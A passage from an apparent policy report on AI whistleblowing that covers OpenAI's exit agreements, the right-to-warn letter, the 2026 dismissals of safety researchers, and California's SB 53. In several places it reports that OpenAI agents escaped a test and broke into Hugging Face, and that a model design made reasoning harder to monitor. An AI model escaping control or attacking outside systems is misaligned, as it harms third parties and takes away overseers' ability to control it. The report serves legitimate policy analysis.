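Fraud is a favourable case for a whistleblower because it is illegal, an agency exists to punish it, and invoices or emails can prove it to people outside the industry. A researcher who objects to the lawful training run described earlier, which would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, has none of these advantages. The researcher's evidence is a forecast, and equally qualified colleagues may disagree with it.

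The studies also leave out most of the people who said nothing and most of the reports that led nowhere, which makes whistleblowing look more effective than it is. It is harder to tell whether the studies overstate or understate the harm to whistleblowers. People who expected the worst retaliation may have kept quiet, which would make the harm look too small. But Constantine Cannon's *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance* notes that Wilde's records came from retaliation cases, so they leave out employees who weren't punished, which would make the harm look too large.

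The findings about employees' behaviour should carry over to AI companies fairly well. Staff there also learn about problems as a by-product of their work, and outsiders are even less likely to discover a model used only internally than a false invoice. There is no reason to think that AI managers retaliate less than others, or that AI researchers are braver than they say they are. Protection and financial rewards should lead more of them to report, but the rewards would have to be larger, because a researcher who was dismissed with $2 million of unvested equity would lose fourteen times the expected reward in the False Claims Act study.

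Hotline reports could be useful at an AI company, as they are elsewhere, because they reach managers before the harm is done. A safety team that files many complaints may do so because it trusts the people who read them. If a developer's hotline has received no reports for a year, its board should find out whether staff know it exists.

The estimates of success do not carry over to AI companies. Fines, settlements and corrected accounts all depend on a breach of the law. Proposals to reward AI whistleblowers with a share of the money recovered face the same difficulty, because the share is worth nothing if the government recovers no money. The companies Wilde studied improved because they feared an investigation, but an AI company has much less to fear from a complaint that its lawful plan is unwise. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues,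 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts. For each of four kinds of serious risk, between 66 and 75 per cent agreed that protecting AI whistleblowers would effectively reduce it. But these are opinions, and the survey asked the experts to assume that competent regulators would be enforcing the rules.

Some disclosures about AI would look much more like fraud. If a company tells a regulator that it tested a model for dangerous abilities, and an employee has messages showing that it skipped the test, people can see that the company lied whatever they believe about the future of AI. The research on fraud gives her reasonable grounds to think that a report will have consequences. De George's fifth condition is therefore easier to meet for a broken promise or a false statement than for a dangerous plan, even when the plan matters far more.

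For disputed forecasts, Challenger is a better guide than any of the fraud studies. It is a discouraging one, because Boisjoly and his fellow engineers failed to stop the launch even though they had data from two dozen flights and a specific temperature limit, and NASA had said it would respect their company's refusal. A forecast about a new AI model usually has much less evidence behind it. Managers also hear many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and a company that stopped work for each of them would never release a model. The argument over the O-rings was settled when the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. An argument about AI might continue for years, because a model that has caused no harm so far may be safe or may not yet have been in a situation where it could cause harm.

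Boisjoly's memo described the failure he expected six months before the launch took place, so Thiokol could not plausibly tell the commission that nobody had seen the danger coming. An AI researcher who objects to a training run could still follow his example by recording what she expects to go wrong, which test would reveal it and by when. The record probably wouldn't stop the run, but a board or regulator could check it later without having to decide in advance whose forecast was better.

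## What happens to AI staff who raise concerns inside the company?

An AI researcher who writes down her warnings, as Boisjoly did at Thiokol, also needs to be free to show them to someone. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI usually gave up much of that freedom to keep shares they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, using units that worked much like shares. People normally keep their vested equity, the part they have already earned, when they leave a company, but OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a further contract. It contained a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company, even with facts already public. The ban had no end date, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked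 losing vested equity that could be worth millions of dollars.

The contract also barred people who signed it from revealing that it existed, so it stayed secret only as long as everyone signed. While it was secret, job applicants couldn't take it into account when comparing offers, and an outsider who noticed that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI couldn't tell whether those staff were content or contractually barred from speaking.

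Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, but wasn't sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was risking the money for the right to give his opinion, since the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing secrets.

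Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements on 17 May, and she later said OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known the documents allowed this. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions. In a memo, OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless both sides had made the same promise, and removed those terms from its standard exit papers.

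There is strong evidence that Kokotajlo and Piper caused this reversal. OpenAI's change matched the complaint in detail and came within days, before any regulator or legislator had acted. OpenAI also gave up little by making it. The company did not have to delay a model or lose a customer, and if it had never taken anyone's units, it lost only the ability to threaten to do so. The agreements also embarrassed OpenAI while it was trying to recruit people who worried about its trustworthiness.

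Other companies had used similar terms. After questions about Anthropic's severance agreements in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing non-disparagement terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's version, though only five have said publicly that the company released them. It also quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which pointed out that OpenAI's promises would not stop another company from proposing equally broad restrictions.

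In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the government. According to Transformer, they said staff appeared to need permission before making such reports. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent them. Five senators asked Altman for an explanation. There is no public record of the commission acting on the complaint.

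### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name.

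They asked AI companies for four commitments, which have had different fates:

1. **Stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks.** OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done this. Most of the other companies have not said clearly whether their agreements restrict warnings about safety.
2. **Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.** OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, which it had opened about two months before the letter. But a company hotline is not a route to an independent body, so this is at most partly met.
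3. **Support a culture of open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets.** OpenAI staff did criticise it in public. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him in October 2026, for reasons that remain in dispute.
4. **Do not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.** There is no public sign that any company has agreed to this.

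The fourth request is the hardest for a company to grant. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process if one existed, much as De George's conditions require. But each employee would still decide when that process had failed, and a company can't easily give thousands of people that power over its secrets.

Signing the letter seems not to have ended the AI safety career of anyone who gave their name. According to AIWI, Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run research organisations. But these people have rare skills, and the six who stayed anonymous may have had more to fear.

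### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and said it had long had such a policy. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. Transformer criticized it for offering few specific guarantees and for running its reporting channels through the legal team. The same lawyers would defend OpenAI if the employee later sued or went to a regulator, so they would have a conflict of interest from the start.

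OpenAI revised and expanded the policy in January 2026. The Information described this as a response to concerns that AI start-ups were ignoring rules that apply to every company. In a preliminary evaluation, AIWI still found three problems. The protection against retaliation may be a voluntary promise that an employee can't enforce, and the people handling reports are not clearly independent of the company's lawyers, HR department and executives. OpenAI also hasn't ruled out using legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, to withhold an investigation's findings from an employee who sues.

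Anthropic followed with its own policy in December 2025, but accounts differ on how much the company disclosed. The Information describes OpenAI's revision as following similar steps by Anthropic, while AIWI says Anthropic shared details and promised to publish the whole policy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to its models' abilities, had already created a separate channel in October 2024. Staff could anonymously report a breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. Reports about the officer's own conduct would go to members of the board, and the officer had to tell the board about other substantial cases. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, let any employee report a suspected violation through the Raising Concerns Policy and committed the company to investigate. Employees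 at both companies could therefore report conduct that was lawful but broke a safety rule. California's SB 53 has since gone further on the board's role by requiring large developers to share anonymous reports of catastrophic danger with their officers and directors every quarter.

The researcher in the earlier example, whose company planned a training run that departed from its safety policy, could use such a channel. But she would have no breach to report if management rewrote the policy before the run, or if the policy was vague enough to permit it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most were vague about major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who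 could veto a decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

Most other developers disclose less about whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies out of ten on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. According to AIWI, as of January 2026 Anthropic had 10, OpenAI and Google had 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had 0 because they had published no such protection. Staff at those five companies may have protections that outsiders can't see, but a protection can't reassure an employee who doesn't know about it. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish a policy. Meta has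 used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her critical book about the company.

AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has campaigned since 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its founder, Karl Koch, also wants "Level 2 transparency", which means publishing statistics on how many reports a company receives and what happens to them. These would be more informative than the policy itself, because a company can publish an excellent procedure that nobody trusts enough to use. By late 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing such statistics. One company, which Koch would not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Two of the largest developers did publish or expand their policies during the campaign, but SB 53 and European law also gave them reasons to do so, so it is hard to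 say how much AIWI contributed.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times investigation whose reporters saw the messages. The workers also said that OpenAI added no further security measures, and that for months managers had brushed aside similar questions or acted on them too slowly. Months after the emails, in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

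An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all such reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in its research and testing.

Better monitoring might well have caught the attack. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when OpenAI later replayed the incident. This supports the two employees' general complaint, but OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what had happened, so the replay makes the problem look easier than it was. It is unclear how specific the emails were. A warning that monitoring was inadequate was correct, but did not identify which test would go wrong.

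The complaints about security began before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to a Reuters investigation from November carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for weaknesses.

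OpenAI answered that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It added that the shared store does not contain the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. So the company made much of the change that staff had wanted, but only after a break-in that led to official inquiries. On the earlier scale, the internal warnings had no visible effect before July. They became public because employees spoke to reporters without permission. Members of Congress later complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to their questions about the incident did not mention the warnings.

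### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had spent the summer investigating how the Hugging Face attack had happened and working to preserve chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. Both projects brought them into contact with people outside OpenAI. Investigators had relied on chain of thought to reconstruct the attack. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should protect this reasoning, and their co-authors included Wang and leaders from several AI companies.

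OpenAI had meanwhile changed the design of its models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a conventional language model passes information forward through a stack of layers before it writes each piece of text. Astra sends some information back through part of the stack, so it can do more of its thinking before it writes. This seems to make the model more capable and efficient, but its written reasoning is shorter and may be harder to interpret. OpenAI itself reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder for people to monitor. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the amount of computation between pieces of text was still within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a 2023 model. He shared the worry that an industry race could lead to models nobody could monitor.

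Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

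Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The scope of the investigation had already caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried METR would get too little access.

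On 1 September, The Information published the article about Astra's design that set off the leak inquiry. OpenAI's security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of being behind the leak and wanted to read his Signal messages with the researchers. Some of those chats used disappearing messages. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

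They say OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. Korbak and Balesni say it objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations. Wang says it told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and never removed it, though she had asked it to nearly a year earlier. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive within minutes and shared the contents with nobody. All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

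OpenAI has disputed parts of this but has not given a full account. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that access to the inbox was not itself the problem in Wang's case. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandled information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

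On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers continue talking openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. Financial Express quotes them as saying that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation. Korbak believed he had acted within those policies.

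The next day, OpenAI's research leaders published a reply, which The Indian Express reprinted. They agreed that the whole industry needed to preserve monitoring, said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They gave no details of the alleged breach of trust, saying that OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private.

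The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. OpenAI dismissed the three on the same day, at the height of a dispute over a technical direction they had all opposed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. However, OpenAI had tolerated harsh public criticism from Korbak and Balesni before the leak inquiry. The differing reasons do not prove a pretext either, since three people can break three different rules. Balesni wrote on X that part of him wished it had been only "a badly executed investigation", mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

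The dismissals could frighten other employees whichever side is right. If staff know only that a colleague talked to outsiders and lost the company's trust, and not exactly which rule she broke, the safe course is to stop talking to outsiders. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff, so the size of this effect is unknown.

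Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted a promise that it would not dismiss people who share safety information. They requested a reply by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published one, and the lawmakers, as members of the minority party, could not compel it to reply.

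On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements gave the dismissed researchers part of what they had asked for, but fall well short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), relaying an NPR report, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

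According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule has a sensible purpose, since one employee may be mistaken. But an employee who wants to warn an assessor privately that a safety test was a sham can't count on these arrangements to hide her identity from the company.

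### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner of its superalignment team, over an alleged leak. In 2023 he had written an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about how easily China could steal the company's technology. NDTV reports that he gave it to some board members later that year, after an outsider broke into OpenAI's messaging system and took details about GPT-4. In a June 2024 interview, Aschenbrenner said the company gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He also said OpenAI told him that the memo was why it dismissed him over the alleged leak instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

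The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers for comment. According to The Free Press Journal, he called it a harmless brainstorming document. As in the 2026 cases, a critic of management lost his job over contact with outside researchers. Unlike in those cases, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, so outsiders could judge whether the offence was serious enough to justify firing him. Many thought it was not. A company might learn from this to say less the next time, though there is no evidence that OpenAI reasoned in this way.

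Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, a leader of the superalignment team, all appear not to have signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. All three had left by mid-May 2024. The company thus quickly lost several of the few employees who had not signed, but two of the three resigned, so this is not a record of retaliation.

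The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material, and doubted that the company could keep children from using it. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation absolutely false. Outsiders have even less evidence for judging this case than the leak cases, because the alleged offence concerns how two colleagues dealt with each other, and an employer has good reasons to keep such evidence private.

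In all these cases, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to the person's dissent, and the person rejected it. One would expect this pattern if the company was using pretexts, but also, roughly, from a large company with many outspoken employees, since some of them will break rules and journalists are more likely to report the dismissal of a critic than that of an unknown employee.

### The company's case for secrecy

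OpenAI's fear of leaks is well founded. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, reported by NDTV, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charges have not been tried in court. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

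The arrest came twelve days after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and had no reported connection with them, but it shows why a security team can't simply trust people it knows. A spy and a conscientious researcher may both collect documents outside their own projects, talk to outsiders on encrypted apps and delete the messages. Disappearing messages are, as Korbak said, a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a researcher if her phone is stolen. But they also prevent an investigator from confirming that an innocent researcher shared nothing.

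The design of a model is also an especially valuable secret. A rival that learns how Astra works may save months of research, and if OpenAI's critics are right about the danger, the rival would also be building models that are harder to monitor. Anthropic protects its designs too. Under its agreement to give METR's staff access like an employee's, Anthropic's own staff are supposed to share information freely, but Hindustan Times reports that the agreement excludes model architectures because of the risk of leaks. A safety researcher who wants outsiders to discuss a risky architecture therefore has to talk about what her employer most wants to hide.

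Among OpenAI's critics, the employees behind the Reuters report wanted fewer people to see sensitive work, while the dismissed researchers wanted outside experts to see more of it. A company can do both by giving a few trusted outsiders deep access and reducing everyone else's, though fewer colleagues would then know enough to object.

Secrecy is a weaker defence of how OpenAI handled the dismissals. Without revealing anything about Astra, the company could have told each researcher in writing what they had done and published clear rules for talking to outside assessors. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three researchers as saying that employees no longer know where they stand. OpenAI may have worried that written reasons could become evidence in a lawsuit, but withholding them on those grounds protects its legal position, not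 its technology.

Outsiders cannot establish what information OpenAI believes the three researchers mishandled, whether any of it reached The Information, or who else might have been the source. They also don't know how OpenAI treats people who break the same rules but never criticise it, which would be the most revealing comparison. The researchers' suspicion would look much stronger if several engineers who had never opposed a model design had used Signal for work and received only a security lecture, while dismissals in such cases would strengthen OpenAI's account. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can punish a real offence more harshly because it is tired of the offender.

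Some of this may come out in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's allegation that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, though it concerns the incidents with its agents, not the dismissals.

An independent investigator could examine the evidence sooner without making it public. The investigator would need the security team's file, the researchers' account and the records of comparable cases, and would have to report to directors who had no part in the decision. Staff would also need a confidential way to give evidence, which they lacked during the inquiry into Altman's dismissal, according to the Washington Post, as cited by Transformer. The three researchers addressed their letter to board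 members and the committees that oversee safety. OpenAI's research leaders gave the public answer, in which they defended the decision and did not offer an independent review.

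## What does the law protect?

The 2024 right-to-warn letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is still legal. When the two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring, for example, the company may not have been breaking any law.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the gap with an invented company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee who reported this to a government agency in confidence would have any legal remedy if the company then fired her. California has since banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk,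 but releasing such a model would usually still be legal.

### Employment at will

Nearly all American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. A whistleblower therefore has to find an exception that fits her case. No federal statute covers private-sector whistleblowers in general. As the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. State courts may also rule that a dismissal violated public policy, but an employee can rarely predict before she speaks whether a court will rule that way.

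Until 2026 the main exception for staff at frontier developers was section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, since most of these companies have their headquarters there. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. They need reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. The section doesn't protect contractors, or employees who report dangers that break no law.

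Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law also discourage disclosure. A court may refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the whistleblower might have to go through a lawsuit to find out. Since 2016, a federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who describes a dangerous but lawful model design to an official cannot rely on that immunity.

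An SEC rule also forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the commission fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over severance agreements that made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. The OpenAI insiders who complained to the commission in 2024 relied on this rule.

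The rule offers little help with a dangerous training run, which is a securities violation only if the company has misled investors about it. Securities law may matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected its employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor.

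### Refusing the work

American law gives employees less protection for refusing work than for reporting concerns about it. Under federal workplace safety rules, an employee may refuse a task if she reasonably believes it puts her in real danger of death or serious injury, if her employer won't remove the danger, and if there is no time to call in an inspector. These rules cover dangers to people at work, so a researcher cannot use them to refuse to train a model because it might harm the public.

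California also forbids employers to punish an employee for refusing to take part in illegal activity. In 1980 the state's supreme court let Gordon Tameny sue the oil company Atlantic Richfield, which he said had dismissed him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. But an employee who refuses work has to be more certain that it is illegal than one who reports it, because the refusal is protected only if the activity would actually break the law. If she makes a reasonable mistake about that, she could lose the protection.

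New York's general whistleblower law goes further. It protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity, even a lawful one, that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But few frontier AI researchers work in New York. In most of the United States, a researcher who declines a lawful project on moral grounds depends on her manager's goodwill or on being hard to replace.

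### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly closes the gap. It protects some reports about dangers that break no law, and it makes more company conduct illegal, so employees have more violations to report. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls "large frontier developers", have additional duties.

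Only a "covered employee" has the new protection for reporting dangers that break no law. The definitions published by FindLaw describe this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft leads to injury or loss of property, and a loss of control over a model if someone is hurt. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this wording could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk, and a court may have to decide which. Contractors are excluded, although developers often hire them to test models for dangers.

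A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

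- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. An employee may have no protection for reporting that a model could help criminals carry out a huge cyberattack under their own direction. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a model could cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents without meeting the definition. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it doesn't protect a Google researcher who objects to lawful military uses of Gemini.

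The break-in at Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. OpenAI's agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, but nobody has reported deaths or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted that incident might not have qualified for protection unless she had reasonable grounds to think the same weakness could lead to something far worse.

The section of SB 53 on disclosures, also published by FindLaw, lets a covered employee report a danger before anyone is hurt, and she needs reasonable cause, not proof. The San Francisco Public Press went too far when it reported that employees have protection only after harm has occurred, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. It based this on the list of critical safety incidents, most of which require an injury, but that list determines who is a covered employee, not what she can report. Critics are right that she may struggle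 to show why she expected more than 50 casualties.

Employees outside the safety team gain more from the company's new duties. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, tell the truth about its compliance, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Under section 1102.5, any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these rules can report it.

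This could also help the researcher whose company plans a training run that departs from its safety policy. If the policy is part of the published framework, the departure may break California law. Management could still rewrite the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't list journalists or outside safety groups. The Institute for Law & AI thinks even members of Congress may not count as a federal authority.

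Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punished her. SB 53 doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify her or require the channel to be independent of the company's lawyers.

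The rules on proof favour the employee. She has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, that burden could force an employer to produce evidence it would rather keep private. But these rules apply only if the employee made a protected disclosure, and talking to an outside evaluator does not count as one.

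An employee who alleges retaliation can sue the company herself, as National Law Review notes, whereas only the attorney general can enforce most of the company's other duties under SB 53. She can also ask for a temporary court order, which might give her the job back while the case continues. When considering that request, the judge has to take into account whether the alleged retaliation would frighten her colleagues. The company can't suspend the order by appealing.

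Lawyers disagree about how much money a whistleblower could recover under California's AI law. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells employers that staff may seek damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. The law's whistleblower section provides for lawyers' fees and court orders and doesn't mention damages, but it preserves remedies under other state laws. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a company with revenue in the billions.

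### Why California narrowed the bill

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. In July 2025 the bill still covered contractors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between 2 and 5 September, just before the final votes, narrowed the definition of a covered employee. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, criticised the change.

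Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest explanation. He said companies had worried about bad publicity and insiders revealing proprietary information. He added that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. Encode wanted to protect the public without forcing companies to constantly defend themselves against whistleblowers.

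State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved. He called the law a bold step because it protected reports about safety practices that might not be illegal. This protection is new for AI, but the San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports and also covered contractors.

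The companies' concern about trade secrets is reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Criminals could also learn from a public disclosure how to reproduce a dangerous ability. But these risks are a better reason to limit who may receive a report than who may make one. An engineer who writes to the attorney general in confidence reveals nothing to the company's rivals, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

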